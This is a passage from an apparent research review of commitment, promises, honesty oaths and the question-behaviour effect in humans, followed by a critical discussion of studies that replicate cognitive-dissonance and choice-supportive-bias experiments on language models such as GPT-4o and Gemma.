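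Only one of the 11 experiments directly compared a public commitment with a private one. In 1976 Michael Pallak and William Cummings asked homeowners to save energy and told half of them that the local newspaper would list them as "public-spirited, fuel-conserving citizens". These homeowners used less gas and electricity than those who had committed privately, although both groups had heard the same 20 minutes of advice. After a month the researchers told the public group that the newspaper would not print their names. The difference still lasted another 12 months, but for gas it appeared only in winter.

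If the homeowners had only been protecting their image, they should have stopped once they no longer had an audience. Lokhorst suggests that the flattering label may have changed how they saw themselves, which would fit self-perception theory. But then the label could also explain why they did better than the private group from the start, and we could learn little from the experiment about the effect of publicity itself.

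More publicity did not always help. In a study of 23 firms in Jackson, Michigan, some firms expected a newspaper advertisement that thanked them by name for saving energy, and others expected one that also gave the amount each had saved. Both groups used less gas than a control group, but the firms that expected only thanks used the least. Lokhorst reports that the other firms resented having their savings published, and the researchers thought that those that could not show good savings had given up.

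### When an announcement takes the place of the act

In 2009 Gollwitzer, Sheeran and two colleagues reported that an audience can also make people act less on their intentions. They studied intentions connected with an identity, such as a law student's intention to read law journals because she wants to become a lawyer. In three experiments, students acted less on such an intention when another person had taken notice of it than when nobody had. The difference appeared over a week of ordinary life and in the laboratory. When the researchers compared students with strong and weak commitment to the identity, they found the difference only among the strongly committed.

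A fourth experiment suggested a reason. Students whose intention somebody had noticed felt closer to being the kind of person they wanted to become. On this account, being a lawyer is partly a matter of other people seeing you as one, so a law student who tells a friend about her ambitious reading plan gets some of what she wanted before she has read anything. Telling a friend about a planned flu shot should not have this effect, because hardly anyone wants to be known as a vaccinated person.

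These were small experiments from before preregistration became common, so the result needs a large replication before anyone relies on it. Later work suggests publicity can help under other conditions. In 2020, Howard Klein and colleagues reported that people were more committed to a goal, and performed better, after telling it to someone they considered higher in status. But these were mostly performance goals, and an audience can check whether someone reached a target, so the study is a poor test of the claim about identities.

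### Promises with money at stake

Breaking a pledge to recycle usually doesn't hurt anyone in particular. Economists have studied promises in games where one player can gain at another's expense by breaking her word. Gary Charness and Martin Dufwenberg published the best-known of these experiments in 2006. Player A could end the game with $5 for each player or trust player B. If A trusted B, B could either take $14 and leave A with nothing, or take $10 and have a die rolled, which gave A $12 five times in six and nothing otherwise. If A received nothing, she could not tell whether B had taken the $14 or the die roll had gone badly.

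When B could send A a message beforehand, the share of Bs who chose to roll rose from 44 to 67 percent, even though nothing obliged B to keep a promise. Charness and Dufwenberg also found that Bs rolled more often if they believed that A expected it, and took this as evidence for guilt aversion, the dislike of giving people less than they expect. But the causation could run the other way, because a B who already means to roll may assume that A expects it.

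Christoph Vanberg dealt with this problem in 2008 by switching partners, the method that the earlier example of Ana and the stranger anticipated. His experiment went as follows:

1. Two players exchanged messages before either knew who would decide about the money. Many promised to roll if they got to decide.
2. The computer made one player in each pair the decider.
3. The computer gave half of the deciders a new partner. The decider knew about the change and could read the messages that the new partner had exchanged with somebody else. The new partner did not know.
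4. The decider chose whether to roll or keep the larger sum.

Suppose Ana promises Ben that she will roll, and the computer then pairs her with Carl, who has received the same promise from Dana. Guilt aversion predicts that Ana will be as generous to Carl as she would have been to Ben, and the word-keeping account predicts that she will be less generous to Carl.

The results favored the word-keeping account. Deciders who still had their original partner kept about three-quarters of their promises. Deciders with a new partner who had received a promise from someone else rolled only a little more than half the time, although the two kinds of partner had similar expectations.

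The result also counts against a general drive for self-consistency. Ana still remembers saying "I will roll" when she meets Carl. If people simply wanted to act in line with their earlier statements, changing the partner should have made little difference. People seem to have felt bound mainly to the person who received their promise, much as the low-ball effect weakened when a different person made the second request.

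The switch in Vanberg's experiment shows that an expectation has little effect when somebody else created it, but it leaves open whether Ben's expectation matters to Ana after she has given him her word. Florian Ederer and Alexander Stremitzer tested this in 2017 with a random device that determined whether a player got the chance to keep her promise. The device was more reliable for some pairs than for others, so some recipients had better reason to expect the money. Players who got the chance kept their promises more often when the device was more reliable.

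One way to combine the two findings is to add both costs from the earlier example. Ana has $10 and has promised $4 of it to a stranger who puts the chance of payment at *p*. Breaking her word costs her a fixed amount *c*, plus *g* for each dollar of disappointment, so keeping the money is worth

10 − *c* − *g* × 4*p*

to her, and she pays if *c* + 4*gp* is greater than 4. With *c* = 2 and *g* = 1, she pays anyone who thinks it more likely than not that she will. If the experimenter gives her a new partner, both costs disappear and only ordinary generosity remains. Ederer and Stremitzer propose a similar theory, in which expectations affect a person's behavior once she has made a promise.

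These games reveal little about whether people keep promises because of how they appear to others, since the die in Charness and Dufwenberg's game hid what B had done. Two experiments by Norbert Kerr and colleagues, which Lokhorst describes, tested this more directly by having participants make commitments in a group discussion and then act either anonymously or under observation. Participants kept their commitments about equally well either way, even when the experimenter could not have found out. People may therefore need someone to make a promise to, even if nobody has to check that they keep it.

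Even so, people often break promises. *Words or Deeds?* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports that people broke about a quarter of their promises in earlier games. It also analyzes games in which 42 Chinese university participants chatted with language-model agents before each decision to cooperate or defect. When participants said they would cooperate, they defected 27.6 percent of the time, and almost half of all defections came straight after such a statement. Participants gave up nothing by saying they would cooperate, and 96 percent of stated decisions were to cooperate, so such a statement was little help in predicting what a participant would do.

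### Signing a form

Tax and insurance forms usually ask people to sign at the end that what they have written is true. In *Signing at the Beginning Makes Ethics Salient and Decreases Dishonest Self-reports*, Shu, Mazar and colleagues (2012) argued that a signature at the top would reduce dishonesty by making people think of honesty before they filled in the form. Besides laboratory experiments, they described a field experiment in which an insurance company's customers had to report their cars' odometer readings. Driving more can raise the premium, so customers had a reason to understate their mileage. Collins recounts in *A default of disbelief* that those who signed at the top reported about 2,428 more miles per car, or 10.25 percent more, than those who signed at the end. Various government agencies adopted signing at the top.

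Kristal and Whillans later joined the 2012 team to test the idea again. In *Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty* (Kristal et al., 2020), they ran five related experiments with 4,559 participants and found no benefit from signing first. They then repeated one of the original laboratory experiments with a large sample and a preregistered plan, and again found no effect.

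The journal retracted the 2012 paper on September 13, 2021 (*Living #100*, 2023), after other researchers presented evidence that someone had fabricated the insurance data. Nina Mazar, who co-wrote the paper, points out in *Living #100* that the direct replication had no control condition. The replication therefore shows that moving the signature made no difference, but not whether signing anywhere on the form is better than not signing.

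### Which oaths reduce cheating

A meta-analysis of 124 effects found that honesty oaths, pledges and honor codes increased honesty by an average of d = 0.27 compared with no oath. Publication bias may have inflated that figure, and the lowest corrected estimate was 0.14. The oaths and situations varied so much between studies that nobody could tell why some oaths had worked and others had not.

Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues (2025), in *Effectiveness of ex ante honesty oaths in reducing dishonesty depends on content*, compared 21 oaths in an experiment with 21,506 people in Britain and the United States. Participants earned money in an online sorting task, reported their own earnings and paid the Red Cross a 35 percent tax on what they reported. Someone who earned £2 and reported £1 would keep an extra 35 pence and have a compliance rate of 50 percent. Roughly a thousand people took each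 oath, either before the task or just before reporting, and another 953 took none.

On average, an oath increased compliance by about four percentage points, a small effect (d = 0.09). Ten of the 21 oaths had a statistically significant effect, with estimated gains of 4.5 to 8.5 points. The preprint, *I Solemnly Swear I'm Up To Good* (2024), gives the results for each wording. The table shows some of them as raw averages, which differ slightly from the estimated gains. Each wording adds a sentence or phrase to the plain oath, except for the oath that names the exact act and the oath on one's honor.

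| Oath | Tax compliance | People who underreported |
|---|---|---|
| No oath | 82.3% | 31.3% |
| Plain oath to give honest information "in this study" | 85.0% | 27.5% |
| Names the exact act, reporting income from the sorting task | 89.7% | 18.5% |
| States that misreporting is forbidden | 89.4% | 21.5% |
| States that dishonesty takes money from the Red Cross | 88.5% | 22.2% |
| States that most people think honesty is right | 87.0% | 24.3% |
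| "I am an honest person" | 84.7% | 27.8% |
| Swears "upon my honor" | 84.5% | 28.1% |
| Presents honesty as compassion and empathy | 84.2% | 28.4% |
| Promises honesty "to earn the trust of my fellow citizens" | 82.7% | 28.8% |

The plain oath raised compliance by 2.7 points. A difference this large would arise by chance about one time in 15 if the oath had no effect. Replacing the vague phrase "in this study" with a description of the exact act raised the gain to 7.4 points. Zickfeld said in Scientific American's *Making a Pledge Can Encourage Honest Behavior* that this oath "nearly cut cheating in half". The tax lost did fall by nearly half, from 21.9 to 11.6 percent of the total, but the share of people who cheated fell by about two-fifths. Because this was the best of 21 results, it is likely to be partly luck. After correcting for this, Zickfeld and colleagues estimated the best oath's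 effect at d = 0.17.

The oath "I am an honest person" did no better than the plain oath, though it should have been among the best if people keep oaths to protect their view of themselves. Swearing on one's honor added nothing either. Zickfeld and colleagues discuss a theory that people cheat to the extent that they can find an excuse and still think well of themselves. People can easily feel generally honest while rounding up a figure in their own favor, but this is harder after they have declared that this very figure will be correct. The researchers who proposed the oaths did not foresee which would work best, so this explanation came after the results.

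People complied about equally well whether they ticked a box or typed out the whole oath. Taking the oath just before reporting worked slightly better than taking it before the sorting task (d = 0.07), but the researchers had decided beforehand to treat any effect below 0.15 as too small to matter.

Results outside the laboratory have been less encouraging. Tobias Cagala and colleagues had some university students sign a declaration before an exam that they would not cheat, but this did not reduce cheating. Zickfeld and colleagues describe the results of field studies on exams, taxes and insurance fraud as mixed or null. Students already know that cheating on an exam is forbidden, so they learn little from a declaration, whereas a participant in an unfamiliar online game may wonder whether underreporting is allowed. Students also have more to gain from cheating than a few pence, and they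 are less free to refuse to sign when a university asks them to.

### Content, audience and cost

The evidence that an audience strengthens a commitment is weaker than the usual view implies. Deutsch and Gerard's unsigned sheets worked as well as the signed ones. The energy study added a flattering label to its public condition, so its result may not be due to publicity alone. In the oath study, some oaths worked without a visible audience. Publicity probably helps when listeners want the person to succeed and can see whether she does, but few experiments have varied it on its own.

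There is better evidence that people keep their word when breaking it would wrong a particular person. In Vanberg's experiment, a promise had less influence on the decider when someone other than the person who had received it stood to lose the money. The pressure to keep a promise is mostly internal, since nobody punished the deciders. Judging by the oath on one's honor, more solemn language does not seem to increase that pressure, but putting the promise in writing may. In one of the recycling studies that Lokhorst reviews, spoken and signed promises worked equally well for two weeks, but afterwards only the people who had signed kept recycling at the higher rate.

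The evidence is strongest for specific content, because Zickfeld and colleagues randomly varied the wording in a very large sample. Promises show a similar pattern. Zhang and colleagues cite a study of a high-stakes game show in which contestants who made explicit, unconditional statements cooperated more than those who hedged. But the contestants chose their own words, so those who planned to defect may have preferred to hedge.

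Participants can also learn a rule from an oath's specific wording, such as a statement that misreporting is forbidden. They might follow the rule because they have read it, whether or not they feel bound by the oath. Everyone in the study who read such a statement also had to commit to it. A group that only read it would have shown how much of the effect came from giving one's word.

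## Randomized trials of asking people what they will do

If asking people whether they expect to vote makes them more likely to vote, then even a casual statement about the future can change behavior. Researchers have tested this question-behavior effect on voting, medical screening, shopping, blood donation and many other behaviors. Estimates of the effect have shrunk as the trials have improved.

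### Predicting one's own vote

The psychologist Steven Sherman first showed in 1980 that asking people to predict their behavior can change it. In one experiment, he asked people whether they would agree to spend three hours collecting money for the American Cancer Society, and 49 percent predicted they would. When later asked to do it, 31 percent agreed, compared with 4 percent of people who had made no prediction. The predictions overstated by 45 percentage points how many people would have agreed without predicting, but making them closed 27 points of that gap. Sherman therefore called such errors "self-erasing". *The question-behaviour effect* (Wilding, Conner and colleagues, 2016) reports that predictions also reduced an undesirable behavior, from 68 to 40 percent.

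*Increasing Voting Behavior by Asking People if They Expect to Vote* (Greenwald, Carnot and colleagues, 1987) reports a trial of the idea in the 1984 presidential election. On the evening before the vote, callers reached 60 Ohio State University students who had registered to vote near campus, and made sure they knew where and when to vote. Each caller then drew a slip of paper to decide whether to end the call or ask if the student expected to vote. All 32 students who were asked said yes, and the caller then asked for their most important reason for voting. County records showed that 26 of them voted (81 percent), compared with 16 of the other 28 (57 percent).

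With so few students, the 95 percent confidence interval for this gap runs from about 1 to 47 points. Greenwald and colleagues acknowledge that the result is not significant under a stricter version of their test. In their parallel experiment on registering to vote, with 62 students, the difference was 7 to 12 points, depending on how they counted students who claimed to have registered elsewhere, and could easily be due to chance.

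Smith, Gerber and Orlich repeated the voting experiment with a larger and more representative group and found no evidence of an effect (*Self-prophecy effects and voter turnout*, 2003). They telephoned registered Democrats and Republicans in a New England town in the two days before the March 2000 presidential primary. The students in the earlier experiment had both predicted whether they would vote and given a reason. The researchers also tested these separately, according to J-PAL's *Self-Prophecy Effects and Voter Turnout in the United States*. Some voters predicted whether they would vote, some gave the most important reason for voting, some did both, and a control group answered two demographic questions. Turnout did not differ significantly between the groups, whether people had voted often or rarely in the past.

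Nickerson and Rogers say the sample was nearly ten times as large as the original. That implies roughly 150 people per group and a margin of error of about 11 points on the difference between two groups. The trial is therefore good evidence against an effect of 25 points, but it could easily have missed one of 5 points. In Nickerson and Rogers's own trial, which was far larger, the prediction call had no clear effect either. Wilding and colleagues pooled eight tests on voting and found an average effect of 0.06 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.03 to 0.16.

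### How the average effect fell

Wood, Conner and colleagues (2015), in *The Impact of Asking Intention or Self-Prediction Questions on Subsequent Behavior*, combined 116 published tests and found an average effect of d = 0.24. Wilding and colleagues covered a wider range of questions, included some unpublished studies and found 0.14. Miles, Rodrigues and colleagues (2020), in *Asking questions changes health-related behavior*, included only randomized trials on health and found 0.06. The table also gives the estimate by Spangenberg and colleagues, as Wilding and colleagues report it.

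| Review | Evidence | Average effect (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Spangenberg and colleagues | 104 studies | 0.28 (0.24 to 0.32) |
| Wood and colleagues | 116 published tests | 0.24 (0.18 to 0.30) |
| Wilding and colleagues | 94 tests | 0.14 (0.11 to 0.18) |
| Wilding and colleagues | The 27 tests with a low risk of bias | 0.07 (0.04 to 0.10) |
| Miles and colleagues | 43 randomized health trials | 0.06 (0.02 to 0.09) |
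| Miles and colleagues | The 6 preregistered health trials | −0.02 (−0.07 to 0.04) |

If half of a group would go for a health check without being asked whether they will, an effect size of 0.06 would raise the share to 52 or 53 percent.

Better methods explain only part of the decline, because the reviews also covered different studies. Wilding and colleagues included questions about past behavior, which had an average effect of 0.07, compared with 0.25 for questions that asked people to predict what they would do. But they also found that studies with a low risk of bias had a much smaller average effect than the remaining studies, which averaged 0.20, nearly three times as much. To count as low risk, a study had to assign people to groups properly, deal with missing data and avoid reporting outcomes selectively, among other things. Six of the seven people who wrote the 2015 review also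 worked on the Wilding review, so the lower figure did not come only from critics.

The choice of whom to count mattered even more. Suppose researchers mail a questionnaire about screening to a thousand people. Half are keen on screening, and 80 percent of them attend, compared with 40 percent of the others, so overall attendance is 60 percent. If only the keen people return the questionnaire, and the researchers compare them with an entire control group, the questionnaire will seem to raise attendance by 20 percentage points even if it does nothing. Wilding and colleagues found seven studies that reported results both ways. The average effect was 0.42 when counting only people who had completed the questions and 0.08 when counting everyone assigned to receive them, which preserves the random assignment.

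Rodrigues, French and Sniehotta (2016) made similar objections in a commentary on the 2015 review. Wood and colleagues had included non-randomized studies and had not formally assessed the risk of bias, yet they suggested that the effect could be "hugely valuable in social policy and public health terms". An earlier review by Rodrigues and others, limited to randomized trials, had found an average effect on health behavior of 0.09, while Wood and colleagues had found 0.29. About a quarter of that gap came from different definitions of health behavior, since the estimate by Rodrigues and colleagues rose to 0.14 when they sorted their studies into Wood and colleagues' categories.

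They also explain why publication bias may be especially common in this research. Researchers often test the effect within a study of something else, by giving some participants an extra questionnaire, and they can easily leave the test out of the paper if they find no effect. Wood and colleagues' correction for missing studies lowered their estimate from 0.24 to 0.15, and the same method lowered Wilding and colleagues' estimate from 0.14 to 0.08.

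### The preregistered trials

Only one of the 41 studies in the earlier review of health trials was preregistered. Miles and colleagues added ten studies, five of them preregistered. The six preregistered trials, with about 59,000 participants, showed no average effect, while the other 37 trials had an average effect of 0.09 (0.05 to 0.13). Chance alone would rarely produce a difference that large.

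In the biggest of these trials, about 20,000 people in Britain received a letter telling them that a bowel cancer screening kit was on its way, along with a questionnaire. About 20,000 others received only the letter. The questionnaire asked about people's intentions, the benefits they saw in screening and how much they would regret not taking part, but it did not raise participation. A second trial, with more than 4,600 people, found no effect on registering as an organ donor.

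Questions about regret cannot fully explain the null average in the preregistered trials, because one of those trials, on students' drinking, asked only about behavior. Wood and colleagues did find a smaller average effect in the ten tests that included regret questions (0.08) than in the rest (0.26), and suggested that people may find such questions manipulative and resist. However, that difference disappeared when they adjusted for other features of the studies.

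Miles and colleagues conclude that the effect is probably genuine but small and inconsistent, partly because it remained at 0.07 in the trials with a low risk of bias. But those trials are still subject to publication bias, because researchers can run a careful trial and leave a null result unpublished. Miles and colleagues found signs of publication bias and acknowledge that it could account for the whole effect. The average effect on health behavior could therefore be zero or a little under a tenth of a standard deviation.

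The 43 results behind the average also differed a good deal. About 54 percent of the variation between them was beyond what chance would produce, and Miles and colleagues could not explain most of it. The largest effects came from small samples. Two flossing trials, with 157 people in total, had an average effect of 0.50, while six screening trials, with more than 56,000 people, had an average of 0.04.

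Even a small effect matters to people who design trials. Suppose researchers testing an exercise program give everyone a questionnaire about exercise at the start. If the questionnaire leads some of the control group to exercise more, the program will look less effective than it is. Miles and colleagues wrote their review to inform official British guidance on this problem.

Rodrigues and colleagues argue that what matters for public health is whether a questionnaire changes behavior more than an ordinary reminder does. Most trials compare the questionnaire with nothing or with unrelated questions, so a positive result may only mean that reading about a screening appointment helps people remember it.

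### Desirable and undesirable behavior

Most trials ask about things people think they should do. Wood and colleagues found positive average effects for health, consumer and prosocial behavior, but an average of −0.05 (−0.23 to 0.13) in 18 tests on risky or otherwise undesirable behavior. Social desirability, combined with the type of behavior, was one of the few features that still predicted the size of the effect when they analyzed many features together. Wilding and colleagues found that questions increased healthy acts (0.17) and, if anything, slightly reduced unhealthy ones (−0.07, −0.15 to 0.00). Among studies with a low risk of bias, these effects shrank to 0.10 and −0.03, and the second could easily be zero.

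Individual studies have found effects in both directions, which makes these averages less reassuring for a school that wants to survey its students about drugs. Some found that people ate less fatty food after being asked about it, while others found that questions about illegal drug use increased it. In a 2007 study that Spangenberg and colleagues describe, people who answered questions about vices such as skipping class and drinking then did these things more than a control group. The researchers proposed that the questions had activated a liking for these activities that people would not admit to. If that is right, the effect of a question depends on whether a person is drawn to the behavior, even if she knows that others disapprove of it.

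### Testing the explanations

Few researchers had measured people's discomfort or how readily their attitudes came to mind, so Wood and colleagues tested the explanations indirectly. They rated each study on a feature that should make the effect larger if a given explanation is correct, and then fitted a line

effect size = *a* + *b* × rating

across the 116 tests. A positive *b* would support the explanation. For example, if dissonance causes the effect, questions should work better for behaviors where people would feel worse about not doing what they said.

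| Explanation | What the reviewers rated | *b* (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude accessibility | How favorable attitudes probably were, combined with the share of people who answered | 0.05 (0.001 to 0.10) |
| Cognitive dissonance | Likely discomfort if behavior did not match the answer | −0.05 (−0.12 to 0.01) |
| Mental simulation | How well the wording fitted likely attitudes, which should make the act easier to imagine | −0.11 (−0.20 to −0.02) |
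| Fluency | How closely the question matched the behavior measured later | −0.03 (−0.11 to 0.05) |

Only attitude accessibility had a coefficient in the predicted direction. It explained less than 0.1 percent of the variation between studies beyond chance, and it was no longer significant after adjustment for other features. Mental simulation had a significant coefficient in the opposite direction from the one predicted.

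This is weak support for any of the explanations, but it doesn't refute them. The reviewers had to guess how uncomfortable or favorable the participants would have been, and when two reviewers rated the same studies, they agreed only moderately on several scales. Errors in these ratings tend to pull *b* toward zero even when an explanation is correct. The studies also differed in many ways at once. For example, 91 percent of laboratory studies measured behavior immediately after the question, compared with 4 percent of field studies, so it is hard to tell whether the effect is larger in the laboratory or fades with time.

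Spangenberg and colleagues analyzed a different set of studies and reported some support for each of their four families of explanations. They knew of three direct comparisons between explanations. All three counted against attitude accessibility, but each supported a different alternative.

A newer experiment by Wilding and colleagues favors the dissonance explanation. One group received a questionnaire about bowel screening, a second received the same questionnaire with an offer of £5 for returning it, and a control group answered unrelated questions. In the unpaid group, 97.8 percent returned their screening kits, compared with 94.3 percent of the paid group and 94.5 percent of the control group. The researchers argue that payment gave people an outside reason for answering and so prevented dissonance, as in Festinger and Carlsmith's experiment with the dull tasks. But the payment justified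 filling in a form, and it's not obvious why that would make people more comfortable about skipping the screening. In the 2015 review, the effect was also larger in studies that paid participants than in those that didn't (0.36 against 0.19), the opposite of the pattern in this experiment.

A sense of commitment to the person asking does not clearly explain the effect either. If it did, questions should work better in person or by phone than on paper or a screen. Wood and colleagues found almost no difference, with average effects of 0.22 and 0.24. Wilding and colleagues found a larger effect for face-to-face questions (0.23) than for mailed ones (0.06), but no significant difference when they compared studies with more and less contact with the experimenter.

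Researchers haven't established why asking people what they will do can influence their behavior, so nobody can say with confidence which people a question will influence, or for how long. The human evidence also gives developers little reason to expect that asking an agent how it will behave will change what it does.

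## Consistency experiments repeated on language models

Researchers have adapted several human consistency experiments for language models. In the induced-compliance experiments described earlier, students argued for a policy they opposed and then rated it. In *Kernels of Selfhood*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) gave a similar task to GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, using essays about Vladimir Putin. One of the researchers, Eddie Harmon-Jones, had defended the human free-choice findings after a large replication failed to reproduce them. For people who build agents, the important question is whether a model's later answers follow an earlier statement because the model made it, or only because the statement is in the context.

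### Essays for and against Putin

The first study consisted of 150 separate ChatGPT conversations with the memory feature turned off. In 50 of them, the researchers asked GPT-4o for an essay of about 600 words arguing that Putin was a good or a bad leader. They told it that it could freely choose the side, but that they already had some essays against Putin and needed more in his favor. In another 50, they asked for more essays against him. In the remaining 50, the control group, GPT-4o wrote about the normal distribution.

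The researchers then announced an unrelated task and asked GPT-4o to rate Putin from 1 to 7 on his leadership, his effect on Russia, his economic policies and his vision. They told it to ignore the essay and rely on its broad knowledge. They asked each question in a separate branch of the conversation so that one rating could not influence another. Compared with the control group, the ratings were higher after favorable essays (d = 2.16) and lower after critical ones (d = 1.80).

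That result alone does not suggest dissonance, because 600 words of praise in the context may make further praise more likely. Lehr accepted this point in Harvard's *Can AI be as irrational as we are or even more so* (2025), but argued that the earlier praise could not explain why the effect was larger when GPT-4o had a choice.

The researchers preregistered the second study, which tested the effect of choice in 900 conversations, 150 in each of six groups. Half the prompts repeated the wording about choosing freely. The others told GPT-4o that it "must" write an essay for one side, or about the normal distribution, and ended with a sentence that began "I insist". The table shows how far the ratings after each kind of essay shifted from those of the matching control group, in standard deviations of all the ratings in the study.

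| Essay | Shift when ordered | Shift when free to choose | d when ordered | d when free to choose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For Putin | +0.95 | +1.24 | 2.01 | 2.75 |
| Against Putin | −0.81 | −1.09 | 1.37 | 1.83 |

Choice increased the shift by 0.29 after favorable essays and 0.27 after critical ones, both statistically significant. About three-quarters of the full shift therefore occurred without choice.

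It is misleading to compare these values of d with those from human experiments, as Lehr and colleagues do when they stress that the model's are far larger. Students differ in their politics, while repeated runs of one model differ mostly by chance, so the standard deviation used to calculate d is likely to be much smaller for the model. If an essay moved the average rating by half a point in both cases, and the standard deviation were 2 points among students and 0.25 among runs, d would be 0.25 for the students and 2 for the model.

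With 150 conversations per group, the averages for these prompts are fairly precise. But the study used only one wording for offering a choice and one for giving an order, so it does not show that other wordings would produce the same difference.

### Were the freely chosen essays better?

GPT-4o may have written more persuasive essays when it was free to choose, which could explain the effect of choice on its ratings. To check, Lehr and colleagues had Claude 3.5 rate all 600 essays about Putin on how good a leader the writer seemed to consider him, how positively the essay portrayed him, how clear the writing was and how satisfying the argument would be. Adjusting for Claude's ratings barely changed the effect of choice.

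This makes a large difference in quality unlikely. However, four scores cannot capture everything in a 600-word essay, and GPT-4o had the whole text in its context when it rated Putin. An experimenter could rule out differences between the essays as the cause by swapping them, so that essays written under orders followed the free-choice prompt and freely written essays followed the prompt that gave orders. Any remaining effect of choice would have to come from the prompt.

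Even then, something other than the idea of choice might have caused the effect. The prompt that gave an order named the required side repeatedly and ended with "I insist", while the other prompt mentioned a shortage of essays. Any of these differences could have affected the ratings. Testing many versions of each prompt would show whether the effect depends on the meaning those versions share or on a particular phrase.

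### The dispute over what the result means

Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025), in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, object that everything a language model does depends on the text in its context, so context is not a rival explanation that a free-choice condition could rule out. They add that small, arbitrary changes in a prompt's format or wording can greatly alter a model's output, and that Lehr and colleagues have not shown that the effect of choice is more than sensitivity to such changes.

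Cummins and colleagues also repeated the first study three times, varying who wrote the essay. In some conversations the model wrote it, as before, and in others the user supplied it. They ran one version in the chat interface and another through the programming interface that software developers use. In the third, they put the whole exchange into a single block of text and labeled the essay as written by either the model or the user. The ratings moved toward the essay's position in every condition of all three versions.

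An essay can change a model's ratings even if the model did not write it. Dissonance and self-perception theory cannot explain that, because both require the person to have done something. Ratings shifted in every condition, but they may still have shifted more after the model's own essays. Cummins and colleagues also left out the comparison between choosing an essay and being ordered to write one, which was the main evidence for the original claim.

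In *Reply to Cummins et al.*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) reject the charge that they treated the model as human. They point out that they had called the behavior mimicry and said it was not evidence of sentience. In the abstract, they also announce new data that "invalidate" the letter's evidence, but they do not describe the data there. To answer the letter's experiments, new data would have to show that an essay has more influence when the model wrote it than when a user supplied the same text.

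Context explains much better than dissonance why GPT-4o's opinions shifted even when it was ordered to write. Lehr and colleagues call a substantial shift without choice atypical of people and suggest that context may have caused GPT-4o's. In the large human replication, however, students told to write changed their opinions about as much as students who were free to refuse. A shift under orders is therefore unusual mainly compared with the older experiments, and it is no better evidence of dissonance in GPT-4o than in the students.

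The effect of choice is harder for Cummins and colleagues to explain. It must come from the context, but that would be equally true if choice had made the shift smaller, so a useful explanation has to identify what in the text made the difference. Sensitivity to arbitrary wording is one candidate, but it doesn't predict that choice would strengthen the effect of both kinds of essay by nearly the same amount.

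Bem's idea of judging attitudes from the outside suggests another explanation that does not require the model to feel discomfort or have a self. Someone reading one of these conversations would learn more about the writer's views from an essay the writer chose to write than from one the writer was told to write. A model trained to continue human text could have learned this pattern, and would then give the ratings that such a writer would probably give next.

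Lehr and colleagues also argue that sensitivity to choice implies some functional counterpart of a self, at least as a point of reference. But a novelist who does not share a character's attitudes can still predict that the character will defend a view more warmly if she chose it than if she was forced to recite it. Sensitivity to choice shows that GPT-4o's output depends on how the prompt describes the writer's situation, but not that the model has a view of itself that would persist in other conversations.

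### Similar answers from different causes

GPT-4o's training text very probably contained descriptions of Festinger and Carlsmith's study and many textbook summaries of dissonance theory, including the claim that free choice produces more attitude change. Lehr and colleagues used a standard instruction from that literature, so the model could have reproduced the expected result by following a pattern it had learned, even if it did not recognize the experiment.

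The human replication makes this possibility more plausible, because GPT-4o behaved more like the textbook account than the students did. If GPT-4o had learned the tendency from how people actually respond to such tasks, we would expect a smaller difference between choosing and following orders. This argument isn't conclusive, because everyday writing may contain the pattern even if a short laboratory task doesn't produce it in students.

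No published study appears to have repeated the choice experiment on a newer model. A replication on models with different training would help, especially one with unfamiliar topics and instructions unlike the published ones.

Kundu and Goswami (2025) used fresh scenarios in *AI Through the Human Lens*, but their test of dissonance is much weaker. GPT-4o and a smaller version of it wrote about 200 scenarios involving contradictions. Three other models responded, and a fourth model scored the responses for contradiction, coherence, the complexity of their justifications and stability when the context changed slightly. Kundu and Goswami report that the models contradicted themselves and rationalized extensively.

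A long justification is not necessarily a rationalization, however, since developers train models to explain their answers. The scoring is also confusing, because higher scores for coherence and stability mean a more consistent response, yet a higher total is supposed to mean more dissonance. The test doesn't manipulate choice or measure attitudes before and after, so it cannot distinguish dissonance from ordinary errors in reasoning.

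*Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change* (2026) instead rebuilds classic experiments as simulations in which artificial actors follow specified decision rules. In one, an actor learns that it must eat a dead earthworm, waits alone with it, and then unexpectedly gets the option of measuring the worm instead. The researchers can test whether a rule reproduces the way people come to accept an unpleasant act before they perform it. Because they wrote the rule, they know more about what produced the behavior than anyone knows about what produced GPT-4o's ratings. But a rule that reproduces human behavior may still differ from the process that produces it in people.

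### Keeping an earlier answer

People tend to favor an option once they have chosen it, which psychologists call choice-supportive bias. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model keeps an answer more often when it can see that the answer was its own. They asked Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model, to choose between two latitudes for a city. A second prompt then gave advice from another, fictitious model and asked for a final answer. The advice either agreed with the first answer, disagreed with it or was blank.

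The researchers also hid the model's first answer in some trials by replacing it with "xx". They could not do this with a person, who would remember her answer. Gemma changed its answer in 32.5 percent of cases when its first answer was hidden and 13.1 percent when it was visible. When the answer was visible and the advice was blank, Gemma never changed its answer. GPT-4o and o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model, also showed the bias.

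Some of the difference comes from randomness. With the first answer hidden, Gemma in effect had to answer the question again, and its two answers could differ by chance. Showing the first answer lets the model repeat it, which prevents these chance changes without increasing the model's commitment to the answer.

But a control experiment suggests that simple repetition is not the whole explanation. When the prompt attributed the visible answer to another model, Gemma changed its answer 33.2 percent of the time, compared with 31.3 percent when the answer was hidden. This counts against the view of Cummins and colleagues that a model does not meaningfully distinguish its own text from someone else's. The essay and latitude results may differ because a long essay contains arguments that can influence the ratings no matter who wrote it, while a single-letter answer contains none.

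The model had no memory of choosing, so it could identify its own answer only from the text in the context, including the labels on each turn. This text might be enough for an agent to treat a rule marked as its own differently from one marked as someone else's. A false label could therefore have the same effect.

Kumaran and colleagues compared the models' changes in confidence with those of an ideal reasoner who follows Bayes' rule. Suppose such a reasoner is 75 percent confident in answer b, and an adviser who is right 70 percent of the time recommends a. Its confidence in b should fall to

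(0.75 × 0.30) / (0.75 × 0.30 + 0.25 × 0.70) = 0.56.

If the adviser recommends b instead, its confidence should rise to about 0.88. The models gave too much weight to advice that contradicted them compared with advice that agreed. A visible answer made a model less likely to change its answer, but an objection could have more influence than it deserved, so a written commitment may not reliably protect an agent from bad advice.

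### When someone contradicts a stated position

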